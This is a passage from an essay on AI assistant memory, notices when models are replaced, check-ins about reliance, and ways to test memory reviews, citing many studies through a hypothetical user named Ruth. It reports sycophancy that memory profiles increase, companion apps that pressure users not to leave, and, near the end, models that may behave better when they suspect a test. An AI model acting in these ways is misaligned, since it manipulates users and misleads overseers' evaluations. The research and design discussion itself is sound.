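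Even a perfect reminder that the assistant is an AI doesn't tell users which system they are talking to, and many care more about that. An assistant's notes about Ruth are stored outside the model, so the company can replace the model and keep the notes. "This is an AI" is true of both models, so the reminder wouldn't reveal the change. The next morning the assistant still has her glossary and the name of her former partner, but its jokes, patience and willingness to criticize her translations may all be different.

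In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role play from its companion app, Replika, without warning users. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. Many users described their companions as cold, or as having lost their personalities, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

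*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that the update made users feel their companion was no longer the same one. This feeling was associated with mourning and with a lower opinion of the "new" companion than of the "original". Users had paid for the feature they lost, which explains some of their anger but probably not their mourning.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't sell as a companion. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people had been using for over a year, from ChatGPT's menu. Some users said they had lost a friend. Others wanted the old model back because they had built their work around it. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

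On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users only 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that just 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still a few hundred thousand people. The figure probably also understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, since free users couldn't select it.

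OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o. The model had a reputation for flattering its users, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update after a few days because it was so sycophantic. A warmer model can be worse for the people who love it. That supports replacing the model, but not overnight.

The April episode also shows that a model's name doesn't reliably indicate how it behaves. The menu listed "GPT-4o" before, during and after the update, though the model's behavior changed twice. Users notified only of new model names would not have learned of either change.

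Current law, in SB 1119, requires a company to assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a "substantial modification" to a companion chatbot, which means an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. The company doesn't have to tell children that their chatbot is about to change.

### What a useful notice would contain

By the rule for Ruth's prompts, replacing a model calls for a notification, because it adds no new source of information and no new purpose. A useful one might read:

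> On March 3, a new model will start writing your assistant's replies. It will use the same saved memories, including your glossary. In our tests, it gave shorter answers and disagreed with users more often. You can try it now, and you can keep using the old model until June 3.

Companies are most likely to leave out the third sentence. They tend to announce that a new model is better, which doesn't help Ruth plan. If she knows that the new model disagrees more, she won't take its first criticism as a sign that her work has got worse. The company will have compared the two models before release anyway, so it should have something specific to report.

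The overlap lets people compare the models themselves, so Ruth could give both the same paragraph and see which translation she prefers. A three-month overlap won't always be possible, because running an old model costs money and a company may have to withdraw an unsafe one quickly. If safety is the reason, the company should say so in the notice.

If a user is attached to a companion, the company should also ask what to do with its memories. Some users will want the new model to have everything, so that as little as possible is lost, while others may find it unbearable for what feels like a stranger to use a private nickname. The company could let users carry the memories over, start without them, or set them aside and decide later. If the user doesn't answer, the company should set the intimate notes aside under the narrowing rule.

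The notice should come from the company, in its own name, rather than from the character, because the company made the decision. A companion that announced its own departure, and perhaps said it was afraid, would make the loss more painful and give a false account of what is happening. Such a message would also be an effective way to sell an upgrade.

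## Checking in about reliance and time spent

Laws that require an AI reminder every three hours treat all long conversations alike. Someone who spends three hours translating a contract would get the reminder, while someone who spends twenty minutes a night on a worry she can't stop thinking about would not. A check-in about reliance would have to distinguish between these two kinds of use, and the company sending it may profit from both.

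### Reliance and dependence

Ruth relies on her assistant's glossary much as she relies on her bank. If she could see all the benefits and drawbacks of relying on it, she would almost certainly carry on. Someone who shows an assistant every text before sending it, because she has stopped trusting her own judgment, might not like what she saw. It is reasonable to call reliance a convenience or a support if the person would endorse it on reflection, and dependence if they would not.

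The amount of use is a poor guide to whether someone's reliance is a problem, since a disabled person may use an assistant all day and be glad of it. Addiction research separates wanting something from liking it, and a better sign of a problem is wanting the assistant more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. About 23% came to want it more, judging by their sadness when conversations ended, while liking it less. The study sorted every participant into one of four groups, so random variation in the ratings probably accounts for some of that 23%.

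Someone may reflect on a habit and sincerely endorse it even though it is harming her, especially if she reflects with an assistant that tends to agree with her.

### What memory adds

According to an OpenAI report quoted in AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024), a model that remembers key details creates both a compelling product and "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

Memory deepens the good kind of reliance because Ruth repeats herself less and gets better help. It also makes it harder for her to turn to another assistant or a friend. If she has told the assistant about every argument with her partner for months, she would have to start from the beginning with a friend who has heard none of it.

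The best direct test of chatbot memory found little effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that could access their earlier conversations or one that couldn't. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Those whose chatbot had access saw it as slightly more like a friend, by about 3 points out of 100, but the researchers found no effect on how much people liked it or on their psychological health. But participants couldn't build up much history they would mind losing in four weeks of short chats with a research chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence about someone whose assistant has two years of notes.

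### Profiles and agreement

There is stronger evidence that memory makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls one form of this "memory-induced sycophancy", in which a user's old opinions influence a reply even though the current question doesn't mention them. Suppose Ruth complains in February that her partner is careless with money, and the assistant saves this. When she asks in April whether it was fair to shout at him over a restaurant bill, the model receives her February complaint along with the question.

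Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real people's chats. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each, and the researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice based on Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the posters to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

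| Model | Sycophantic replies with no user information | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The condensed profile had a far larger effect than the chats it came from, which is worrying now that assistants increasingly write such profiles themselves. But GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with the profile or the chats, and the profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout. The dilemmas also weren't the students' own.

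Because agreeing with a user is often correct, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study done at Meta. They used 3,298 messages written for invented users and labeled in advance how well founded each claim was. When the matching user's profile came just before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, so the increase probably came from the match between profile and message, not from the extra text. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, unwarranted agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no user information.

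In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared profiles with passages retrieved from past conversations. Both increased sycophancy, but the profile's effect was almost four times as large. Their measure counts any drift toward the user's preferences, some of which is just personalization, so it probably overstates the harm. They also had the model first consider whether it needed the user's information. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy from 20 to 48 out of 100, still far below the 99.5 it got with no user information.

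All three studies used models older than today's best, and training can reduce the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on the model.

If Ruth asks her assistant whether she talks to it too much, a model that has her profile may well reassure her. A company should therefore use fixed wording for its check-ins, or have the model write them without access to the user's profile.

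### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known experiment on heavy use, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants either typed, spoke to a neutral and professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. They discussed whatever they liked, an assigned personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or an assigned impersonal topic such as how history had shaped technology.

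Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives regression coefficients, which show how final scores varied with daily use or type of chatbot, after adjusting for starting scores.

| Outcome and scale | More daily time | Expressive voice instead of text |
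|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socializing with people (0–5) | −0.05 | +0.03, not significant |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who used ChatGPT more were worse off on all four measures. However, the researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked for longer. Controlling for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't rule out that a bad month led someone to use the chatbot more and see friends less.

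Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Use was also modest, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Emotional dependence started low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

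Two of the findings should make designers cautious. Among heavier users, assigned impersonal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than free conversation was. If Ruth's company looks only for emotional chats, it might miss someone who can no longer make a decision at work without asking the assistant. In Fang and colleagues' data, heavy users of the neutral voice also socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The remedy they suggest, a chatbot that grows more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, could therefore make matters worse for someone who has come to need it.

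### Longer and larger studies

The UK trial supports the concern about dependence, but its results point more to design as a cause. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one additional person ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. When people also discussed emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11.

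In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. After a month, the warmer versions had produced no measurable improvement in loneliness, mood or social connection. A company that relies on users' first impressions would overestimate how much those users will like a warm chatbot later.

The two trials' results on personal conversations seem to conflict. In the UK, people who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who talked freely. The trials used different comparison groups and measures. The UK measure counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, though doing so can be sensible.

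Neither trial lasted longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using the app. People who used it heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and those who were still heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

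The effects were small, and the study was not an experiment. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as chatbots displacing human company, but their analysis used in-person time from only the second survey, so it can't show that in-person time fell. People who had lost touch with friends for other reasons may have kept using the app. Both explanations could be true, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites earlier work describing a loop in which loneliness leads people to companions and continued use deepens their isolation.

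Another experiment weakens the idea that AI companions are unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Together, these studies give a company reason to pay attention to sustained heavy use, especially when a user has little contact with other people. They don't support treating any particular number of minutes as harmful.

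### What companies do

ChatGPT has shown break prompts since August 4, 2025. During a long session, a box appears that reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". Neither button mentions a break, and the one for users who want to stop is worded as praise for the product. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't say how long a session has to be before the box appears. It says only that the company will keep adjusting the prompts so that they feel natural.

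No published study appears to show whether these prompts shorten sessions, reduce dependence or have any other effect. OpenAI could easily measure this but has released no figures. The nearest evidence is about a different product, a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted people to take breaks from desk work. *FocusBuddy* (2026) reports that eight of the 20 people who tried it complained that prompts came at bad moments, such as during a presentation. The pet looked sad when someone skipped a prompt, which one participant said made a short delay feel "like a penalty". Participants didn't object to being prompted, and many wanted a way to postpone the prompts.

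Even a well-timed prompt would miss a user who has short sessions every night. Other work from OpenAI is closer to this problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* makes emotional reliance one of three safety priorities, alongside self-harm and psychosis or mania. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define what is unhealthy. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's announcement of a new section in its guidelines for model behavior, "Respect real-world ties", on avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation. In May 2026, OpenAI also described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

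OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having an AI model check whether ChatGPT's replies break its rules on unhealthy attachment. The test shows whether the replies are acceptable, but a user could still become dependent over the course of many acceptable replies.

Anthropic says it wants to avoid AI that exploits people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Its December 2025 account of how it protects users' well-being focuses on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy, so it deals with reliance only indirectly. But the company has studied reliance in Claude conversations. The Decoder reported that the analysis found emotional attachment in about one interaction in 1,200, and reliance and dependency in about one in 2,500. Some users had made their own memory files to preserve a relationship with Claude between chats, and panicked when a technical fault interrupted it.

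### Three months of talking about one relationship

Suppose Ruth talks to her assistant about her partner for about twenty minutes almost every night from February to early May 2026, before she separates from him.

The company could notice this because it has the time of every conversation, and software could recognize that the subject is usually the same. Coming back to a subject is weak evidence, because people do the same with a good friend or a therapist. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a man returns repeatedly to a chatbot called Psychologist for guidance about a girl he likes, which might be helping him. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A remark like that is much stronger evidence, as is asking the same question for weeks without acting on any answer. How much time Ruth spends with other people may matter most,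 but the assistant would have to ask her because it can't see that.

Software that looks for dependence will mostly flag people who don't have it. OpenAI's rough estimate, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, is that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence. That is 1,500 people in a million. Imagine a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 20,000 by mistake, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. Checking only people with three months of nightly conversations would improve the odds, but the message still has to be one that a perfectly healthy user could receive without offense. It might read:

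> You've talked about your relationship here most evenings since February. The assistant has heard only your side, and its notes about you can make it more likely to agree with you. Are these conversations still helping? You can carry on as before, ask your last question again without its notes, or turn off messages like this.

The message tells Ruth two things she may not have considered and leaves the judgment to her. It leaves out the exact count because "71 of the last 90 evenings" would sound like an accusation, although numbers did get phone owners' attention in the study of location sharing. Asking again without the notes lets her see whether the assistant has been taking her side. If she answers that the conversations aren't helping, the assistant could offer to turn three months of chats into a page of questions to take to a friend or a counselor.

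The check-in could still make Ruth feel ashamed, and she may stop talking to the assistant and have nobody else to talk to. If her partner controls or frightens her, these conversations may be the only safe ones she has, and advice to discuss things with him could put her in danger. He might also see the message, so it should appear only inside the assistant and never on a locked screen. Like a reminder that the assistant is an AI, the message is safest at the start of a conversation.

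Detecting dependence creates its own privacy risk, since the company has to analyze some of the most intimate things Ruth writes. If it records that she may be dependent, that record is sensitive too, and an advertiser or a divorce lawyer might want it. The software could delete the result once it has shown the message. Better still, the company could ask at her yearly review whether she wants check-ins of this kind and how soon they should come. That way she would decide about the monitoring when she wasn't upset.

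If Ruth ignores the message, the assistant should carry on as before. Cutting her off or becoming colder would punish her for not answering. The ICO's six-month wait before repeating a refused request is also a sensible minimum before the assistant checks in again.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Telling that person about a crisis may save a life, but telling Ruth's sister that Ruth talks about her relationship every night would be a serious breach of trust.

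### Check-ins that bring people back

A message that begins "Just checking in" can also be an advertisement. Suppose Ruth hasn't opened her assistant for three days, and at 10 p.m. her phone shows "Just checking in. How did things go with him?" The message sounds kind, but it uses her most painful subject to get her to open the app, and the company could not have written it without the assistant's memory.

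Some companion apps already apply pressure when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used an AI model to play users who chatted with companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and then said goodbye. It sorted the manipulative replies into six types, such as implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user with questions. Five of the six apps used such tactics, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, and some replies described physically holding the user back. A further test on a general sample of people found that the tactics significantly increased engagement. Because an AI model played the users, the audit can't show how often real users encounter these tactics.

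At the end of the UK trial, 44% of participants said goodbye to their chatbot even though it took extra time. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. An app should therefore answer a goodbye warmly and briefly, without asking a question or giving the person a reason to stay.

Companies that make general assistants have a milder conflict of interest. OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, although dependent users return too. A company that sells subscriptions loses little revenue by suggesting a break, since a user who stops for the night will probably still be subscribed in the morning. A message that might lead her to need the assistant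 less is harder for such a company to send.

A few rules would make check-ins about reliance harder to misuse. The company could show them only to people who have already opened the assistant, and never use them to contact someone who has stayed away. It could keep offers and upgrades out of the check-ins. The stop button could end the conversation without another reply. Staff who write the check-ins should not receive bonuses based on how many people come back.

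## Testing whether check-ins work

A company could follow all of these rules and still not know whether its check-ins work. No published study appears to have tested a periodic memory review in a major assistant. Researchers have tested memory many times, but mostly to see whether an assistant can recall a fact. Recall matters to Ruth when she needs her glossary, but testing it doesn't show whether she knows what else the assistant keeps.

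### What memory tests measure now

OpenAI evaluated its June 2026 memory system in three ways. One test uses requests that ChatGPT can answer well only with a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns. Another checks whether ChatGPT's suggestions fit the user's preferences, such as vegetarian meals for a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose answers change over time, such as where to find dinner for someone who has come home from Singapore. OpenAI published the results as charts, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the figures.

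| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, but a system could score 100% on all three tests even if its summary page omitted half of what it had stored. None of the tests measures consent or whether users understand what ChatGPT has stored. The preference test comes closest, because OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences. But OpenAI gives no separate score for these instructions, so nobody outside the company can tell how often ChatGPT follows them.

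Outside researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. LoCoMo, from 2024, is one of the best known. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), it consists of conversations between two simulated people that average about 600 turns and span up to 32 sessions. Some of its questions ask about things neither person ever said, and researchers often leave these out. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) did so partly because most of the methods it compared can't handle them. A test of memory reviews should keep these questions, because if Ruth asks what the assistant has about her divorce and it has nothing, it should tell her so.

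*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Its 500 questions cover facts that come up in passing. For example, a simulated user reveals that she has bought a car by asking about car insurance, much as Ruth mentioned her knee while rescheduling work. The benchmark also tests whether an assistant notices that a fact has changed, and 30 of the questions have a false premise that the assistant should reject. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published memory systems score 68% to 85% on LongMemEval. It adds that every correct answer in the benchmark is something a speaker said, so LongMemEval doesn't test guesses like Ruth's supposed anxiety about alcohol.

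Assistants can also use memory too much. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items on irrelevant, repetitive and sycophantic uses of memory. Scores fell by 26% to 61% once a model had memory. In 200 of the items, the user refers to a plausible memory that the system doesn't hold. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting these without memory, but only 22 to 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly either way. Both models are old, but this fault would ruin a memory review, because Ruth could ask whether the assistant remembers her nut allergy, get a false yes and rely on it.

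None of these benchmarks asked real users what they thought. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had 40 people keep a diary with an AI companion for four months, which produced 1,872 sessions. Each session used one of seven memory setups, chosen at random, ranging from a summary of earlier chats to that summary plus the full history. Accuracy on standard memory questions rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but user satisfaction barely changed. Every setup included the summary, so the study tested the effect of adding more memory and can't show what happens with none.

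Sumida and colleagues also examined 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. With the full history, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but it used only 7.9% of those facts in its natural reply. An assistant can therefore store much more than it mentions, so Ruth can't tell from its replies what it has stored.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a memory review. It had an assistant report what it held on a topic, using five memory systems, and scored whether each answer was complete, gave the sources of the memories and contained nothing invented. Scores ranged from 65.9% to 84.0%. Users then asked the assistant to forget or change a fact. The best system carried out 47% of the deletions, three of the five carried out none, and no system carried out more than 3.66% of the changes.

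The test of changes is strict. If a user has moved, the assistant must also update every answer that depends on the move and stop mentioning the old address. Some of the systems had no usable way to delete things on request in this setup, so the figures describe research software, not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, the system that gave the best account of its memory was among those that deleted nothing, so a user could get an accurate review and then find that her decisions to delete things had no effect.

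Goel and colleagues also think a memory system should ask for approval before it stores or uses something, if the user requires it. They list this behavior as "not covered" by any of their ten benchmarks.

### Measures for a memory review

A better test would follow a review from the record it shows to the consequences of what the user decides.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of stored items that the review shows |
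| Correctness | Share of shown items that match something stored |
| Sensitive coverage | Share of stored sensitive items that the review shows |
| Understanding | Share of questions about their own memory that users answer correctly |
| Decisions | Share of users who deliberately keep, correct or delete something |
| Regret | Share of decisions that users later reverse or wish they had made differently |
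| Burden | Time taken, and the share of users who find the review annoying or upsetting |

Suppose Ruth's assistant stores 40 items and her review shows 30, of which 27 match stored items. Coverage is 27 ÷ 40, or 67.5%, and correctness is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%. Dividing 30 by 40 would overstate coverage at 75%, because it counts three items that aren't in the store.

Suppose that eight of the 40 items are sensitive and the review shows three of them. Coverage of sensitive items is then only 37.5%. The overall figure is higher because the review also shows 24 of the 32 harmless items, mostly from her glossary.

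A review is correct if it matches what the assistant has stored, whether or not that information is right. If the assistant has recorded that Ruth is anxious about alcohol, a correct review shows her that guess so she can fix it.

These calculations are simple for a list of saved memories but harder for a synthesized profile, because someone has to decide where one item ends and the next begins. "Ruth translates contracts for two clients in Berlin" could be one item or three. Two people should split the text independently, and the researchers should publish the rule they used. Otherwise, a company could raise its coverage score by counting differently.

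A review may also put painful notes under a collapsed heading, so testers could report two coverage figures, one for what Ruth sees on the first screen and one for everything she can open from it.

To measure understanding, testers could show Ruth six statements, four from her assistant's memory and two that are plausible but made up, and ask which ones the assistant has stored. They could also ask a practical question, such as whether deleting a chat deletes the memories that came from it. Asking people how well they understand is easier but less reliable, since a clear and friendly page can make someone feel informed when she isn't.

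Because regret takes time to appear, testers could wait about a month after the review, then remind Ruth of what she decided and ask whether she would do the same again. They should ask about the items she kept as well as those she deleted. If deleted notes stay recoverable for a few weeks, the number that users restore is a useful second measure, because it doesn't rely on their memory of how they felt.

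### Getting the true record

A company can calculate coverage from its own database. Outside researchers need another way to see the store, and the GDPR provides one by giving people the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. The ChatGPT records that Dash and colleagues studied came from such requests, and the same method could test a summary page in four steps:

1. Volunteers save a copy of the summary page and ask the assistant to list everything it remembers about them.
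2. On the same day, they ask the company for their data, and specifically for any profile and any inferences about them.
3. When the data arrives, they save the summary page again.
4. Two people separately match the items in the summaries with the items in the data.

The researchers need the second summary because the company normally has a month to reply, and a profile that the assistant keeps updating may change in that time. If an item appears in the data and the second summary but not in the first, the assistant may have added it after the first summary, so the researchers shouldn't count it as an omission.

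The company's reply may also be incomplete. If it left out the synthesized profile, the researchers would undercount what the company stores and overestimate how much of it the summary covers.

Researchers can get around part of this problem by opening test accounts and telling the assistant a scripted set of facts. They then know what they told it, but not what it stored. If the summary doesn't mention that a user collects lighthouse stamps, the assistant may never have saved that fact. But if the assistant later suggests a trip to a lighthouse museum unprompted, the summary has probably left out something the assistant can use. Odd facts work best because a model is unlikely to mention them by chance.

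Donated records also contain information about people who never volunteered, such as Ruth's brother. To protect them, software on the volunteer's computer could do the matching and send the researchers only the counts.

### Simulated users over many sessions

Before a company tries check-ins on real people, it can test the assistant with simulated users, language models playing people with scripted lives. The script should be written before the conversations. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) had a program generate each fictional user's timeline, including when each fact was true, and only then had a model write the chats and emails. The correct answers come from the timeline, so they don't depend on anyone interpreting the chats correctly. When a benchmark's answers are instead worked out from the chats, they can be wrong. Spencer cites an audit that found errors in 6.4% of the answers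 in the LoCoMo benchmark.

The simulation also has to be long. In Spencer's experiment, the memory system that did best after three weeks of history recalled 96% of the earliest facts. After nine weeks it recalled only 72%, because it had dropped old material to save space, and another system that kept each fact with its source was doing better. Testing a yearly review would need a much longer script, perhaps 40 sessions spread over 18 simulated months.

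Such a script could test four things that matter for check-ins.

| Question | What happens in the script | A good response | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant tell the truth about its memory? | The user asks what it has about her health | It lists the three stored items and no others | It omits one, or agrees that it holds an item she made up |
| Does it choose a fitting time? | A review is due, but she has an hour to finish a contract | It waits until the contract is done | It interrupts |
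| Does it hold back in a crisis? | A review is due, and she writes that she doesn't want to go on living | It deals with the crisis and postpones the review | It asks whether she would like to check her saved memories |
| Does it respect a refusal? | She tells it not to use her health notes, then returns weeks later | It neither uses them nor asks again | It uses them, openly or silently |

Between sessions, the tester should clear the conversation but keep the stored memory, as Goel and colleagues do. Otherwise the assistant might respect a refusal only because the refusal is still in the conversation.

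An assistant that never starts a review would pass the tests about timing and crisis, so the script also needs an ordinary day when a review is due. Goel and colleagues found a similar problem when testing privacy. An assistant without memory revealed private information in only 2.9% of tasks, but its answers were helpful in only 34%.

Refusals are the hardest to test, because an assistant can keep using information without mentioning it. Suppose a simulated user has had a knee operation, and the assistant suggests flat walks whenever she asks about a weekend away. She tells it to stop using her health notes. Four weeks later she asks about another weekend, and it suggests flat walks again. That might be a coincidence, so the tester also needs a twin, a simulated user who is identical except that she never had the operation. If the assistant suggests flat walks to 60% of users who refused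 and 20% of their twins, it is probably still using the notes.

Each test has to run many times because a model's replies vary. If an assistant respects the refusal in all 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, since the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* runs with no failures. For the crisis test, a company should want to rule out a failure rate above 1%, which takes about 300 runs without a failure. Running that test on people in distress would be unethical, which is a strong reason to use simulated users.

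Tests with simulated users can show that an assistant behaves as intended, but not that anyone benefits, because a simulated user can't get tired of reviews, feel ashamed or miss a note she deleted.

### Biased judges and suspicious models

Researchers can measure coverage mostly by counting, but they need judgment to tell whether a check-in was tactful, and a simulation can produce thousands of replies. They usually have another AI model judge the replies, which is cheap but risky. In the LoCoMo audit that Spencer cites, an AI judge accepted 62.81% of deliberately wrong answers.

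AI judges also disagree with each other. The two that compared replies with and without the Reconsider procedure gave the same verdict on only 220 of 400 pairs. In a separate task, they rated replies from 1 to 5, and each was relatively generous to its own company's models. Relative to other models' replies, GPT-6 Pro scored GPT's replies 0.27 points higher than Fable 5.1 did, and Claude's 0.18 points lower. *Before Bringing It Up* warns that the comparison can't show which judge was biased, or whether they just had different standards.

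The choice of judge can change which method ranks higher. In Spencer's experiment, with nine weeks of history, one judge ranked the best memory system above reading the whole history, and a judge from a different model family ranked it below.

A company testing its own assistant should therefore use at least two AI judges made by other companies and show them each pair of replies in both orders, because judges can favor whichever comes first. People should also score a random sample of the replies. Sumida and colleagues did this with 56 replies. The AI judge approved 51.8% of them, and two people approved 51.8% and 55.4%. The similar rates are encouraging, but the judge and the people may have approved different replies. Where possible, it is better to use a test that doesn't need a judge. To find out whether a forbidden fact came back, Goel and colleagues first searched for its exact text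 and used an AI judge only if they found no match.

The assistant may also recognize that it is being tested, because simulated users can behave unrealistically. For example, they may explain themselves in full sentences or have a crisis on the day a review is due. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves with real users. Testers can make the script more realistic by basing it on chats from people who agreed to this use and by including many routine sessions in which nothing is at stake. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the rest, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

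The best test is to compare the simulation with real use. If an assistant respects refusals in 99% of simulated cases but only 90% of real ones, the company shouldn't trust the simulation.

### A randomized trial with real users

Prictor, Lewis and colleagues (2019) published a framework for evaluating dynamic consent in medical research because there was little evidence that these systems had measurable effects. The framework is built around a logic model, which sets out how each part of a program is supposed to lead to the intended result, and also covers how researchers should report their findings.

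The question is still open, even with the framework. Mascalzoni and colleagues used it to organize their account of the CHRIS study, but they call the result an internal assessment and had no comparison group with a different kind of consent. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) still described the value of investing in dynamic consent systems as unclear.

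A logic model for a memory review might have six steps: the review shows Ruth an accurate record, she reads it, she understands it, she makes a decision, the software carries it out, and the assistant's later replies reflect it. A trial should measure every step. If it measured only the result and found no effect, the company wouldn't know whether Ruth had ignored the message or the software had failed to remove a note she deleted.

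The trial could randomly assign users to three groups.

| Group | What users get |
|---|---|
| Usual product | The settings page, with no message |
| Notification | A yearly message with a link to the settings page |
| Memory review | A yearly message that lists guesses, sensitive notes and their recent uses, with buttons to keep, correct or delete each one |

The notification group is included to test whether the content of a review matters or whether any reminder would work as well. The company should assign each person to one group for the whole trial. Sumida and colleagues could change the memory setup between sessions, but reading a review can still affect a user in later sessions.

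A fifteen-month trial would have room for two yearly reviews, in the first and thirteenth months, and leave time for regret to appear afterward. *An Electronic Tool to Support Patient-Centered Broad Consent* is a useful model for the follow-up. Its researchers randomly assigned 734 patients at four Florida clinics to three versions of an electronic consent form, then measured satisfaction and self-rated understanding immediately, after a week and after six months. A memory trial could use the same intervals but test understanding with a quiz instead of asking people to rate their own.

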